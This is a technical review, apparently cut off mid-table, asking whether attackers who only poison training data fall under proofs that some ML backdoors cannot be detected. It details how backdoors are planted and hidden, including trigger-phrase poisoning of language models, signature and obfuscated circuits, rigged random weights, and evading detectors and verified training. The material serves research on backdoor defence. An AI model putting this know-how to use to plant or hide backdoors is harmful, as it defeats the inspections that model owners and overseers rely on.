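# Does an attacker who controls only training data count as the adversary in backdoor impossibility proofs?

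## Backdoors, and three ways an attacker can plant one

A backdoor in a machine-learning model is a hidden behaviour that the model shows only on inputs carrying a particular mark, called the trigger. On all other inputs the model works as its owner expects, so ordinary testing does not reveal the backdoor. The first published backdoor attack that relied on training data dates from 2017, according to the US standards agency NIST (2025). Researchers added a small patch to some of an image classifier's training pictures and changed their labels, and the classifier learned to associate the patch with the new label. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, some backdoors are undetectable by any practical inspection. Their attacker has a great deal of control over how the model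 is made. In most published backdoor attacks on language models, the attacker has much less control and only adds examples to the training data.

A neural network passes an input through layers of simple units, and each connection between units has a strength, called its weight. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes training as the repeated adjustment of these weights using examples. The developer picks a loss, a number that measures how far the model's outputs are from the wanted ones. For a language model, the loss is roughly how little probability the model gave to the word that actually came next. Stochastic gradient descent then reduces the loss. The computer takes a small random batch of examples, works out for each weight whether raising or lowering it would reduce the loss on that batch, moves each weight slightly in that direction, and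 repeats with the next batch. One step replaces the weights w with w − η∇L(w), where L is the loss on the batch, ∇L is its gradient and η is a small step size.

Someone who supplies a training example affects the weights only by changing L on the batches that contain it. Training also uses random numbers in at least two places, to set the initial weights and to order the examples.

### Triggers and verifiers

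*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) gives a small example. A language model is trained to answer questions about capital cities correctly, even when the user suggests a wrong answer. If a user asks for the capital of Peru and adds that it is probably Quito, the model should still answer Lima. An attacker puts the phrase "Quartz ledger:" in front of a fraction of the training questions and changes the answers to those questions so that they follow the user's suggestion, right or wrong. After training, the model still answers Lima to the Peru question, but it answers Quito when the phrase comes first. Accuracy on ordinary prompts stays the same, at about 88% for Khilar's models, so the owner has no reason to be suspicious. Guessing the phrase is impractical because it is four tokens (words or pieces of words) long and the main model has a vocabulary of 49,152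 tokens, which gives about 6 × 10¹⁸ candidates of that length alone.

The verifier is the rule inside a backdoored model that determines whether an input is a trigger. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, writes it as a function V, with V(x) = 1 if x is a trigger and V(x) = 0 otherwise. In Khilar's example, V(x) is 1 when x starts with "Quartz ledger:". The distinction between trigger and verifier matters more when V is 1 on every sentence built on a certain grammatical template, or on every text in a certain style, because there are then more triggers than anyone could list. Blocking one of them helps a defender very little, since the attacker can make another.

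An attacker can also install a behaviour without installing the verifier V. A model that gives the malicious response to every input has a perfect success rate on triggers but has not learned V at all. Kaneko therefore counts an attack as successful only if the model rarely misses a trigger and rarely gives the malicious response to other inputs.

### Control over data, random numbers or weights

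A threat model is a description of what an attacker can do and wants to achieve. The MIT lecture notes *Backdoors in ML Models* (Vaikuntanathan, Choi and Wu, 2026) define the threat model for backdoors broadly, letting the adversary alter the training data, the randomness, the training algorithm or the finished model. This definition is convenient for a lecture, but it groups together attackers of very different strength.

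The data-only attacker seems the weakest of the three, supplying some training examples but controlling neither the weights, the training code, nor the random numbers. This attacker uses data poisoning, which means adding or altering training examples so that ordinary training produces a behaviour the attacker wants. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, assume an attacker who can rewrite a fixed number of examples at will and who wants the model to behave normally whenever the trigger is absent. Each of their poisoned documents starts with up to 1,000 characters of an ordinary text, followed by the trigger and several hundred tokens of random gibberish. A model trained on enough of these (250 sufficed) produces gibberish after the trigger and sensible text otherwise. Anyone who publishes web pages might have this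 kind of control, since the training sets of leading models draw on examples from across the internet. A contractor who writes examples for the later stages of training might have it too. NIST also describes attackers with less control, who can submit inputs but not choose their labels, as when someone uploads files to a malware database and antivirus software labels them.

A randomness-tampering attacker runs the prescribed training on the prescribed data but chooses the random numbers dishonestly. This power was enough for one of the constructions by Goldwasser and colleagues. In their motivating example, a bank pays an outside service to train a classifier for loan applications. The service returns an accurate model but secretly keeps a way to alter a few digits of any application so that the model approves it, which lets the service sell approvals. Even if the bank demands cryptographic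 proof that the service ran the agreed algorithm on the agreed data, it can still end up with a backdoored model unless someone also guarantees that the random numbers were chosen honestly. A rented training service is the most obvious candidate to have this power. NIST lists the random number generator under "source code control", next to third-party libraries, so whoever maintains such a library may have it too.

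The weight-choosing attacker hands over the finished parameters and can set them to anything. A supplier of downloadable models is in this position, and so is the bank's training service if the bank checks only accuracy. The attacker need not have trained the model, because one method in the 2022 paper adds a backdoor to any existing classifier without access to its training data.

An attacker who chooses the weights can imitate the other two if they have the rest of the data and enough computing power. They can train in private on poisoned examples or with rigged random numbers, then hand over the result. It is doubtful whether the other two can imitate an attacker who chooses the weights. A poisoner can only produce reachable parameters, meaning weights at which training can end for some choice of poisoned data. Much of the dispute is about how much smaller that set is than the set of all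 possible weights, and whether it contains the weights that the proofs rely on.

### What an impossibility proof establishes

A detector, in these proofs, is a program that receives a model and outputs a verdict, "clean" or "backdoored". It is feasible if its running time grows no faster than some polynomial in a security parameter n, which one can think of as the length of the attacker's secret key. An impossibility proof in its basic form shows that for every feasible detector there is an attacker strategy that defeats it, where defeat means that the detector does essentially no better than a coin toss. If 𝒜 is the set of strategies open to the attacker, the statement reads:

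for every feasible detector D, there is a strategy A in 𝒜 such that A defeats D.

The order of "for every" and "there is" matters. In the form above, the attacker may tailor the strategy to the detector, so each detector could fail for a different reason. Goldwasser and colleagues reverse the order and prove the stronger claim that a single strategy defeats every feasible detector, including those nobody has written yet. The proof relies on a hardness assumption. A detector that worked against their strongest construction would also solve a problem about high-dimensional lattices that cryptographers believe to be intractable.

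A proof that defence is possible instead shows that there is a detector D that catches every strategy A in 𝒜. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024) point out in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* that the adversary in such a definition is "shorthand for a universal quantifier" rather than a particular program.

The set 𝒜 appears in both statements, and changing it affects them in opposite ways. Suppose a proof shows that some strategy in a large set defeats the detector. If the set shrinks, it may no longer contain that strategy, and the proof would then establish nothing about the smaller set. A defence still holds when the set shrinks, because a detector that catches everything in the large set catches everything in any part of it. So a proof that weight-choosing attackers can always hide does not by itself show whether poisoners can. But a detector that provably catches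 weight-choosing attackers would also catch poisoners, provided the defender has the same access and the same task in both cases.

A toy example from Christiano and colleagues shows how much a small restriction can matter. Inputs are strings of n bits, and every function in the class outputs 1 on exactly one string and 0 on the rest. The attacker has a clean function f and a backdoored function f\* that must differ from f on the trigger x\*, a string picked at random. The defender receives either f with a random input or f\* with the trigger, and must decide which pair it received.

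The order of the attacker's moves determines whether the defender can detect the backdoor here, even though the functions and the defender's tools stay the same. Suppose the attacker sees x\* before choosing f. The attacker then picks an f that outputs 1 at x\* and an f\* that outputs 1 at some other random string. Whether or not the function is backdoored, the defender sees a function that outputs 1 at a random string and an input unrelated to that string, so the defender can only guess. If the attacker must instead commit to f before x\* is drawn, f almost certainly outputs 0 at x\*, so f\* must output 1 there. The defender can then evaluate the function on the input and answer "backdoored" if the result is 1, which is wrong with a probability of about 2⁻ⁿ.

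### Undetectability, and four tasks for a defender

Goldwasser and colleagues call a backdoor undetectable if every feasible test returns "backdoored" with almost the same probability on models from the honest training procedure as on models from the attacker's substitute for it. The difference between the two probabilities must shrink faster than 1/p(n) for every polynomial p. A backdoor is black-box undetectable if this holds for tests that can only send the model inputs and read its outputs, and white-box undetectable if it holds even for tests that have all the weights. White-box undetectability implies black-box undetectability, since anyone who has the weights can also run the model. These terms describe what the inspector can access, whereas in NIST's taxonomy "white-box" and "black-box" describe how much the attacker knows.

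Vaikuntanathan and colleagues also give the white-box inspector the training data. This does not expose an attacker who tampers only with weights or random numbers, because the data are clean. If the attacker had poisoned the data, however, the inspector would have the poisoned examples as evidence.

A defender might want to detect that a model has a backdoor, find at least one trigger (an input that sets off the behaviour), or reconstruct the verifier well enough to predict which inputs are triggers. A defender might also want to remove the behaviour, with or without learning what it was.

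Succeeding at one of these tasks does not guarantee success at the others. A defender who finds a trigger has also detected the backdoor, since running the model on the trigger confirms it. Khilar infers from this that white-box undetectability also rules out finding triggers from the weights. But a defender can detect a backdoor without being able to find a trigger. One of the 2022 backdoors fires only on inputs that contain a valid digital signature. Someone who reads the weights may well notice the part of the network that checks signatures, and could then use it to recognise triggers as they come in. Detection and reconstruction would both have succeeded, but producing even one trigger would still require the attacker's secret key.

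A defender can remove a backdoor without first detecting it. Goldwasser and colleagues analyse a defence that suppresses the backdoor's effect by averaging the model's outputs over many slightly altered copies of each input. It works only if the defender knows roughly how much a trigger can change an input, and an attacker who makes larger changes evades it.

Christiano and colleagues study a problem closely related to reconstruction, in which the defender must judge a single input when it arrives. For some kinds of function, this is easier than learning the whole function. NIST's category of "trigger reconstruction" is about finding a trigger, despite the word "reconstruction" in its name.

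These distinctions matter because the two sides often prove results about different tasks. The 2022 theorems are mainly about detection, while Kaneko, whose paper is the most direct attempt to exempt poisoners from such results, proves a theorem about reconstruction only.

### The question and the main answers

Sources disagree about whether an attacker who controls only training data counts as the adversary in these proofs, and so whether their conclusion that inspection must fail also applies to poisoned models. Kaneko argues that such an attacker does not count, because a defender with as many labelled examples as the attacker can learn any verifier the attacker can install through the labels of poisoned examples. Khilar also takes the proofs to be about an adversary who constructs the weights, and Goldwasser and colleagues wrote that poisoning strategies "likely fail to be undetectable".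 The opposing view is that enough control over the data comes close to control over the weights, so the difference between the two attackers shrinks or disappears. A third view is that the cryptographic proofs are irrelevant because detecting backdoors from poisoned data has its own limits. NIST summarises one such result, that without further assumptions about the attack, nothing distinguishes a backdoor from features that occur naturally in the data. An underlying question for all three views is whether ordinary pretraining, the long first stage in which a language model learns from web-scale text, is already adversarial in the sense the proofs need, since outsiders write most of that text.

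## What the adversary controls in each impossibility proof

In each impossibility proof, the attacker takes one particular step, and in most of them someone who supplies only training data could not take it, because it happens at a stage they can't access. "Undetectable" always means undetectable among some population of clean models. The proofs use different populations, and several of the newer results depend on an unusual choice.

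### A signature check added to a finished classifier

The simpler construction by Goldwasser and colleagues starts from a classifier that someone has already trained. It uses a digital signature scheme, in which a secret signing key lets its holder compute a short string, the signature, for any message. A public verification key lets anyone check whether a signature fits a message but does not help them produce one. The attacker generates a pair of keys and builds a network that treats part of every input as a message and another part as a possible signature. Let the input be x = (w, y, σ), where σ is n bits long, y is a single bit and w is everything else. If h is the original model, with outputs between −1 and 1, the backdoored model h̃ is:

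h̃(w, y, σ) = (−1)ʸ if σ is a valid signature of (w, y), and h(w, y, σ) otherwise.

To use the backdoor on an input, the attacker sets y according to the output they want, signs (w, y) and writes the signature into the last n positions. This changes at most n + 1 positions. In a loan application, these could be the least significant digits of the amounts.

A defender who can only query the model would have to forge a valid signature to see any difference from h, so black-box undetectability follows from the security of the signature scheme. Such schemes exist if one-way functions (functions that are easy to compute but infeasible to invert) exist, which is among the weakest assumptions in cryptography. The backdoor is also non-replicable, meaning that someone who has watched the attacker use it many times still cannot use it on a new input, because each signature is valid only for its own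 message.

The construction does not give white-box undetectability, because the weights contain a signature checker that Goldwasser and colleagues do not try to disguise. They show that for some lattice-based schemes the checker fits into four layers, so it would add little to a large model.

In this construction, the attacker adds a known circuit to the network after training and needs no data. The proof requires that circuit to compute the verification function exactly. An attacker who controls only training data would have to get gradient descent to produce the same circuit from examples.

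Goldwasser and colleagues also consider an owner who trains the delivered model a little further to try to remove any backdoor. On the owner's data the signature checker always outputs "invalid", and small changes to its weights do not alter that, so in most natural versions the gradient for those weights is zero and gradient descent does not change them. They prove, much more generally, that an attacker can convert any network N into a network N′ that computes the same function and that gradient descent never changes, whatever the loss. The attacker places three copies of N side by side and adds an output unit that takes a majority vote. Changing any single weight can affect at most one of the three votes, so the output stays the same and every partial derivative is zero. N′ is only one layer deeper than N and about three times the size.

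This theorem shows that gradient descent stays at such weights once someone has placed the network there. It does not establish whether gradient descent would ever reach them from ordinary starting weights, and a poisoner depends on that happening.

### Random features from a look-alike distribution

Their other construction is white-box undetectable, and here the attacker runs the honest training algorithm on the honest data. The algorithm, Random Fourier Features, trains a network with one hidden layer. It picks the weights of that layer at random and never changes them, so only the output layer learns from the data. Suppose the input has d coordinates and the hidden layer has m units. Unit i gets a weight vector gᵢ from the distribution N(0, I_d), which means that each coordinate is an independent standard normal number, and a random phase bᵢ between 0 and 1. The classifier is

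h(x) = sign( Σᵢ wᵢ · cos(2π(⟨gᵢ, x⟩ + bᵢ)) ),

where ⟨gᵢ, x⟩ is the inner product of the two vectors and the output weights wᵢ come from any standard method for fitting a linear classifier.

The attacker changes only the source of the gᵢ. Instead of N(0, I_d) they use a distribution that no feasible test can tell from it. This distribution comes from a problem called Continuous Learning With Errors (CLWE), in which a sample is a pair (y, z) with

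y ~ N(0, I_d) and z = γ⟨y, s⟩ + e (mod 1), where e ~ N(0, β²).

Here s is a secret direction, γ is a scaling factor of at least 2√d, e is a small error, and "mod 1" keeps only the fractional part. The problem is to distinguish such pairs from pairs in which z is a random number between 0 and 1. Bruna, Regev, Song and Tang showed in 2021 that an efficient solution would yield an efficient quantum algorithm for finding approximately shortest vectors in arbitrary lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. The backdoor's security depends on the assumption that no such algorithm exists.

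To get from CLWE to a backdoor, the attacker in effect keeps only those vectors y for which z is close to 1/2. These vectors lie in thin, evenly spaced layers perpendicular to s, which is why cryptographers call the result "Gaussian pancakes". The backdoor key is the rescaled secret ω = γs. Every weight vector from this distribution satisfies

⟨gᵢ, ω⟩ ≈ kᵢ + 1/2 for some whole number kᵢ.

To trigger the backdoor, the attacker adds ω to the input. Inside the cosine of unit i this adds 2π⟨gᵢ, ω⟩ ≈ 2πkᵢ + π, which is some number of full turns plus half a turn. Full turns make no difference to a cosine and half a turn reverses its sign, so

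cos(2π(⟨gᵢ, x + ω⟩ + bᵢ)) ≈ −cos(2π(⟨gᵢ, x⟩ + bᵢ)).

All m hidden units change sign together, so the weighted sum changes sign too, and the classifier gives the opposite answer. This works for whatever output weights training produces, provided the original sum was not extremely close to zero. In the final version of the construction, the attacker spreads the key over a small random subset of the coordinates, so triggering the backdoor changes only about d^ε of the d coordinates, where ε can be any small positive number.

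The defender sees the architecture, all the weights and the training data. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that the backdoor stays undetectable even if the attacker also reveals the random numbers used. The proof is a reduction in which anyone given vectors drawn from either a Gaussian or a "Gaussian pancakes" distribution can run the training algorithm with those vectors as the hidden layer. A test that could distinguish backdoored models from clean ones would therefore also distinguish the two distributions, which would break the lattice assumption.

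This backdoor is easy to copy, because comparing a single triggered input with its original reveals ω. It is also doubtful how much the key helps the attacker. Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, define a backdoor's strength by comparing the adversarial examples that the key provides with the best ones that an outsider without the key can feasibly compute. The CLWE backdoor scores below one on this measure, so an outsider can compute better adversarial examples than the key provides.

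A more serious limitation for modern models is that training never changes the hidden layer. In most neural networks, the random numbers only set the initial weights, and gradient descent then changes all of them. Goldwasser and colleagues call their construction a proof of concept and leave open whether a backdoor in the initial weights could survive full training. So it is uncertain whether even an attacker who controls the random numbers could plant such a backdoor in a language model.

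They also give a version for a hidden layer of ReLU units, which pass on positive values and replace negative ones with zero. In this version, the attacker uses Gaussian weights with slightly more variance along one secret direction that has few non-zero coordinates. Detecting the extra variance is an instance of sparse PCA, a problem that later attacks on image classifiers also use.

### Functions that the attacker obfuscates

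Goldwasser and colleagues asked whether one backdoor could be both non-replicable, like the signature backdoor, and white-box undetectable, like the random-feature backdoor. The natural tool to try is indistinguishability obfuscation, a procedure that rewrites a circuit as another circuit with the same behaviour. It guarantees that if two circuits of equal size compute the same function, nobody can feasibly tell which one was rewritten. Jain, Lin and Sahai constructed such a procedure in 2021 from well-studied hardness assumptions, but it is far too slow to use in practice.

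Christiano and colleagues use obfuscation to show that efficient defence is impossible when the attacker may choose any polynomial-size circuit. As in their toy example, the attacker commits to a clean function f before learning the random trigger x\*. Here the attacker also picks the distribution of inputs, and the backdoored function f\* must differ from f at x\* and on at most a small fraction of inputs overall. The defender has the complete circuit and can draw as many labelled examples as time allows.

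In the winning strategy, f is an obfuscated pseudorandom function, whose outputs look random to anyone without its secret key. Once the attacker knows x\*, they "puncture" the key, which produces a new key that still gives the right output on every other input but reveals nothing about the output at x\*. To get f\*, the attacker obfuscates a circuit that uses the punctured key on every input except x\*, where it returns a stored wrong bit.

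The proof that the defender fails uses an intermediate circuit that has the punctured key but stores the right answer at x\*. This circuit computes the same function as f, so the obfuscated versions of the two are indistinguishable. It differs from f\* only in the stored bit, and someone who has only the punctured key cannot tell the right bit from the wrong one. No efficient defender can therefore tell f from f\* noticeably better than by tossing a coin, even with the whole circuit and the trigger.

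This attacker chooses f, the input distribution and f\*. A poisoner has to work with whatever task the developer has set, and no developer would want a model that computes a pseudorandom function. But a poisoner has more freedom over the trigger and can pick a convenient one, while the attacker in the game must use a random one. Christiano and colleagues impose the random trigger because an attacker who chose it could too easily insert an undetectable backdoor. Their positive results therefore do not automatically protect against poisoners, even though a poisoner has less control over the function.

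Those positive results show that whether a defence exists depends heavily on the functions available to the attacker. If an efficient algorithm can learn every function in a class from labelled examples, then an efficient defence exists for that class. The defender learns the function afresh several times from small samples, takes a majority vote on the output at the suspicious input, and raises the alarm if the model's output differs from the majority. For a defender with unlimited computing time, a measure of the class's complexity determines whether a defence exists. Small decision trees on uniformly random inputs are even easier to defend, since the defender only has to check whether the input ends up at an unusually deep leaf. Christiano and colleagues leave open whether an efficient defence exists for circuits of logarithmic depth, a much more limited class than all circuits of polynomial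 size.

*Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (Kalavasis, Karbasi and colleagues, 2024) applied obfuscation to neural networks. Goldwasser and colleagues had thought obfuscation's guarantees were too weak to give white-box undetectability. Kalavasis and colleagues avoid this problem by changing the population of clean models. They assume that every supplier, honest or not, obfuscates its networks before release to protect trade secrets and private training data. The honest supplier trains a network, converts it into a Boolean circuit, obfuscates the circuit and converts the result back into a network.

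A dishonest supplier adds one step just before the obfuscation, a check on the least significant bits of the input. If those bits contain a secret seed s\* and a valid signature of the remaining bits, the circuit returns the output the attacker wants. Otherwise, it behaves normally. The circuit stores s\* only as PRG(s\*), where PRG is a pseudorandom generator that stretches λ random bits into 2λ bits that look random.

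The argument for undetectability again uses an imaginary intermediate circuit, in which the attacker stores 2λ truly random bits in place of PRG(s\*). There are 2^(2λ) such strings and only 2^λ seeds, so almost certainly no seed would match. The check would then never succeed, and the circuit would compute the same function as the clean one, so obfuscation would hide the difference between them. No feasible test can distinguish truly random bits from the generator's output, so the circuit with the working backdoor is equally well hidden. The signature makes the backdoor non-replicable, as in the 2022 construction.

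The theorem assumes that one-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation exist. If a network's output does not change too abruptly, the attacker can bring it within any chosen ε of a target value by changing each input coordinate by at most ε. Prompts for a language model have no insignificant digits, so the attacker hides the seed in the wording by steganography, which conceals a message inside innocent text. The delivered network then contains both an honest and a malicious language model, and the seed switches between them. This version is replicable because Kalavasis and colleagues leave out the signature.

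Bogdanov and colleagues object that even the honest models in this setting must contain obfuscated circuits, which makes them contrived as well as impractical. This matters for poisoning because ordinary training has no step that would insert an obfuscated circuit, so an inspector who found one in a model supposedly produced by gradient descent alone would have good reason to be suspicious. The theorem therefore protects an attacker only where obfuscation is already normal practice.

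*Unelicitable Backdoors via Cryptographic Transformer Circuits* (Draguns, Gritsevskiy and colleagues, 2024) describes a backdoor for transformers, the architecture of current language models. The attacker compiles cryptographic functions into transformer modules and so writes them into the weights. *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (Eggen, Reiestad and colleagues, 2026) reports that no polynomially bounded adversary can elicit this backdoor, even with full access to the weights, but that the construction falls short of full white-box undetectability. Like the 2022 signature backdoor, it hides its triggers but may not hide its presence. In both cases the attacker sets the weights directly.

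### Edits to pretrained image classifiers

In *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters*, Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues (2026) set out to study image classifiers like those someone might download, which the networks discussed so far do not much resemble. Their attacker publishes a model in a public repository and can change any of its parameters. The defender has all the parameters and can draw samples from the data distribution. The defender also knows the general method of attack, but not the trigger, the target class or the attacker's random choices.

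Many image classifiers consist of a large encoder followed by a few fully connected layers, and the attacker edits only the latter. They first search for a faint pattern, with a change of at most 24 out of 255 brightness levels per pixel, that pushes the encoder's output along a secret direction s₁ with few non-zero coordinates. They then modify some columns of each weight matrix so that a signal along sᵢ entering layer i leaves it as a signal along a new secret direction sᵢ₊₁. In the last layer, the signal raises the score of the target class. A modified column w becomes

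w + η + ξs, where η ~ N(0, τ²I) and ξ ~ N(0, σ²).

The term ξs carries the backdoor, and the only purpose of η, which is random noise on every coordinate, is to cover it. Even an inspector who knew the original w could subtract it, divide by τ, and be left with the task of distinguishing

N(0, I) from N(0, I + θssᵀ), where θ = σ²/τ².

This is the sparse PCA problem. If s has at most about √d non-zero coordinates out of d and θ is small enough, an efficient solution could also be used to detect a fully connected group of points hidden in a random graph. Computer scientists believe this is infeasible, an assumption called the planted clique conjecture. It follows that every efficient test's advantage over guessing tends to zero as the layers get wider. This guarantee is weaker than the 2022 definition, which requires the advantage to shrink much faster.

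Choudhary and colleagues tested three architectures on three datasets. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, the trigger produced the target class 99.5% of the time for a simple convolutional network, 93.5% for ResNet-18 and 99.6% for a vision transformer. In the same order, the rates were 75.5%, 80.4% and 95.5% on house numbers, and 75.0%, 60.8% and 70.8% on traffic signs, where results varied widely between runs. Further training on 1% of the original data cut ResNet-18's rate on traffic signs from 60.8% to 21.9%, but the convolutional network and the transformer stayed at 99% or above on CIFAR-10.

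They also ran three published detectors on the backdoored models and on clean reference models. The mean distinguishing advantage was 0.12, measured as the share of backdoored models a detector flags minus the share of clean ones it flags. A perfect detector would score 1, and guessing would score 0 on average.

That figure covers only those three detectors, and a much simpler test might have done better. On images of house numbers, the backdoored ResNet-18 classified 85.2% of ordinary images correctly, against 94.3% for the clean reference. A defender who knew what accuracy to expect could often have told the two apart using only a test set. This doesn't contradict the theorem, which concerns very wide layers, but the theorem is evidently a poor guide to some of the networks tested. It fits the vision transformers better, since they lost less than 1.5 percentage points of accuracy on every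 dataset.

The choice of clean reference is more disputed. Pretrained weights, unlike random features, have no known honest distribution, so Choudhary and colleagues compare the backdoored model with the original model plus the noise η alone. They argue that this noise leaves the predictions unchanged wherever the original model is confident enough, and that any sound detector must therefore classify the noisy model as clean. Eggen and colleagues object that the noisy models are no longer a naturally occurring population.

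The objection seems right, at least for a defender who wants to know whether a model came from ordinary training. The theorem does not rule out a test that flags every model with added noise of this kind. Such a test would be unsound by Choudhary and colleagues' definition, because it would flag harmless models. A repository could still use it, and it would raise few false alarms if honest suppliers rarely add such noise.

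Eggen and colleagues propose an attack that uses no added noise. It multiplies the trained weights of one layer by a matrix chosen to strengthen a direction the network has already learned, one that separates two classes. They conjecture that this is undetectable but do not prove it. Their attacker also edits the model after training.

### A backdoor that survives unlimited computing power

All these constructions depend on the defender having limited computing power. Bogdanov and colleagues instead prove what they call statistical undetectability. The distributions of their backdoored and honest models are so close that no test can do much better than guessing, however long it runs.

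The backdoor is also of a different kind, letting the attacker change any input substantially while barely changing the model's output. In a system that compares images by their internal representations, this could make two very different images count as a match. For a model M, two distinct inputs x and x′ are δ-colliding if ‖M(x′) − M(x)‖ ≤ δ. The attacker has a secret vector z such that x and x + z are δ-colliding for every x.

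The theorem applies to deep networks that satisfy three conditions:

- The first layer multiplies the input by an m × n matrix A of independent standard normal numbers, with m much smaller than n, and training never changes this matrix.
- The remaining layers are bi-Lipschitz, which means that they can neither stretch nor shrink the distance between two points by more than fixed factors.
- The inputs are whole numbers from a limited range, as pixel values are.

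The attacker picks z at random from the vectors whose entries are all +1 or −1, and draws each row of A from the normal distribution, conditioned on its inner product with z being tiny. This makes Az ≈ 0, so A(x + z) ≈ Ax, and the later layers receive almost the same values for x and x + z. The attacker does not tamper with the rest of the training, including the data and every weight update.

The proof gives two bounds, both up to logarithmic factors. The total variation distance between honest and backdoored models, which limits the advantage of any test whatsoever, is at most of order √(m/n). The strength of the backdoor is at least of order

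2^(n/m) / (√(nm) · β),

where β is the ratio between the most and the least that the later layers can stretch a distance. Strength here is the smallest collision that an outsider can feasibly find, divided by the worst that the attacker gets by adding z. With m = √n and layers that are not too badly behaved, it grows exponentially in √n. The hardness of lattice problems matters only for this second bound, because it is what prevents outsiders from finding collisions. The first bound needs no assumption at all.

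An efficient test can still achieve an advantage of order √(m/n) by summing the squares of all the entries of A. The sum is slightly too small because each row has almost no length in the direction of z. This advantage shrinks too slowly for the backdoor to meet the 2022 definition of undetectability, although the backdoor resists defenders that the 2022 constructions could not.

The bound is also loose at practical sizes. Bogdanov and colleagues demonstrated the attack on small pictures of clothing, using a network with a 256 × 784 first layer. At that size √(m/n) is about 0.57, so the theorem guarantees very little, and they leave the exact distance for future work. A network under these conditions can still learn something useful, since a simple classifier on top of it reached about 89% accuracy, compared with at most 84% for purely linear models.

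In a separate experiment with a matrix of 10 rows and 100 columns, the planted vector gave ‖Az‖ ≈ 1.6 × 10⁻¹⁰, while the best result from three search algorithms was 0.03. Planting a vector with such a small ‖Az‖ takes the matrix outside the range where statistical undetectability holds. Bogdanov and colleagues think it plausible that efficient tests would still fail to detect the planted vector, but they have no proof.

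### Why checking the training run is not enough

In the random-feature construction and the one by Bogdanov and colleagues, the attacker tampers only with random numbers, so the bank might demand a proof of correct training, but that proof would not expose the tampering. Such proofs come from verified delegation, in which a supplier proves that it ran an agreed program on agreed inputs and the client can easily check the proof.

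The random numbers are an input to the program, so the proof establishes only that the training algorithm, run on this data with these random numbers, produces these weights. This is true even if the numbers were tampered with. The client can't detect the tampering by examining the numbers either, because in the first construction no efficient test distinguishes them from honestly generated ones, and in the second no test does so reliably.

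Goldwasser and colleagues suggest three ways to ensure that the random numbers are drawn honestly. The client can supply them, the supplier can prove that it sampled them correctly, or a group of servers can generate them jointly by a protocol that works as long as at least one server is honest. Any of these blocks both constructions, because the attacker must choose the secret vector and the random weights together. In the random-feature network, honestly drawn weights contain no planted vector. In the network of Bogdanov and colleagues, honestly drawn matrices very probably still have vectors z with Az close to zero, but nobody can feasibly find them.

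Verified training with trusted randomness would also stop an attacker who edits the finished weights, since the edited weights would no longer match the proof. But producing such a proof takes considerably more work than the training itself. Verified training also requires the client to have specified the algorithm and the data. A client who hires a supplier for its expertise has no agreed procedure to check against, and Goldwasser and colleagues leave that case to future work.

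Poisoning passes this check. If the agreed data already contain the attacker's examples, an honest supplier will run the agreed algorithm on them with honestly sampled random numbers and deliver a backdoored model with a valid proof. The data-only attacker therefore has less control than the other attackers but is not stopped by the one defence that reliably excludes them.

### What the 2022 authors said about poisoning

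On a literal reading, the definitions by Goldwasser and colleagues include poisoners. Their attacker may use any efficient procedure that outputs a model and a backdoor key, and adding examples to the data before running honest training is such a procedure. But they prove only that some undetectable strategy exists, and the strategies they give are a hand-built circuit and a rigged source of random numbers. Their theorems therefore don't establish whether an attacker who controls only the training data can plant an undetectable backdoor.

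Goldwasser and colleagues devote one sentence to whether poisoning could be undetectable. They accept that a strategy could in principle involve poisoning, but write that such strategies "likely fail to be undetectable", and cite the spectral defences of Tran, Li and Madry (2018) as evidence. These defences look through a trained model's internal representations of its training examples for a direction along which a small group stands apart from the rest, as poisoned examples often do. They cannot detect the CLWE backdoor unless they also solve the underlying lattice problem.

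This evidence is modest, because the defence worked against particular attacks and no theorem shows that every poisoned dataset must leave such a trace. The defence also requires access to the poisoned examples, which someone who downloads a finished model does not have. Choudhary and colleagues cite more recent work that found separable signatures in the representations of poisoned models, but they too say only that poisoning "can" leave them. The remark is best read as an informed guess about poisoning as practised at the time.

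In five of the seven constructions, someone who controls only the training data could not do what the attacker does. No dataset can affect a random layer that training never changes, and no dataset makes ordinary training obfuscate a network or add the noise that hides edits to a pretrained classifier. The other two, the signature backdoor and the transformer circuits, are less clear because they depend on whether gradient descent can learn a cryptographic function from well-chosen examples. Kaneko's case for exempting poisoners starts by classifying these ways of installing a backdoor.

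| Construction | What the attacker chooses | What stays hidden, and from whom | Could someone with data alone do it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goldwasser and colleagues, signature check | Weights of a circuit added to a finished model | The backdoor, from anyone who can only query the model; triggers, even from those who have the weights | Only if training can build the signature checker from examples |
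| Goldwasser and colleagues, random features | Random weights of the hidden layer | The backdoor, from any efficient inspector with the weights and the data | No, because training never changes that layer |
| Christiano and colleagues | Input distribution, clean function and backdoored function, but not the trigger | Whether an input is the trigger, from any efficient defender with the full circuit | No, because the developer sets the task and training does not obfuscate |
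| Kalavasis and colleagues | A circuit inserted between training and obfuscation | The backdoor, from any efficient inspector with the weights, if clean models are also obfuscated | No, because the step comes after training |
| Draguns and colleagues | Weights of compiled transformer modules | Triggers, from any efficient search, even with the weights | Only if training can build the same circuits from examples |
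| Choudhary and colleagues | Noise and a secret signal in the last layers of a trained model | The signal, from any efficient inspector who compares the model with a noisy clean one | No, because the step comes after training |
| Bogdanov and colleagues | Random weights of the first layer | The backdoor, from any inspector at all, up to an advantage of order √(m/n) | No, because training never changes that layer |

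## The case that a poisoner is a weaker adversary

An attacker who supplies only training examples has to rely on training to put the verifier into the model. Kaneko bases the case for exempting poisoners on this dependence. A defender with similar examples can run the same training, and if the verifier is too hard to learn from examples, the attack fails.

The fear behind this argument comes from message authentication, where someone with the secret key can produce valid messages with very little computation, but nobody else can work out what makes a message valid, however many examples they see. A backdoor with the same asymmetry would defeat every defence that tries to learn the verifier. An attacker can get information about a verifier into a model through several channels, and Kaneko's conclusion depends on which one the attacker uses.

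| Channel | Example | Open to a data-only attacker? | Kaneko's conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels of poisoned examples | Wrong answers to questions that start with a secret phrase | Yes | No cryptographic asymmetry |
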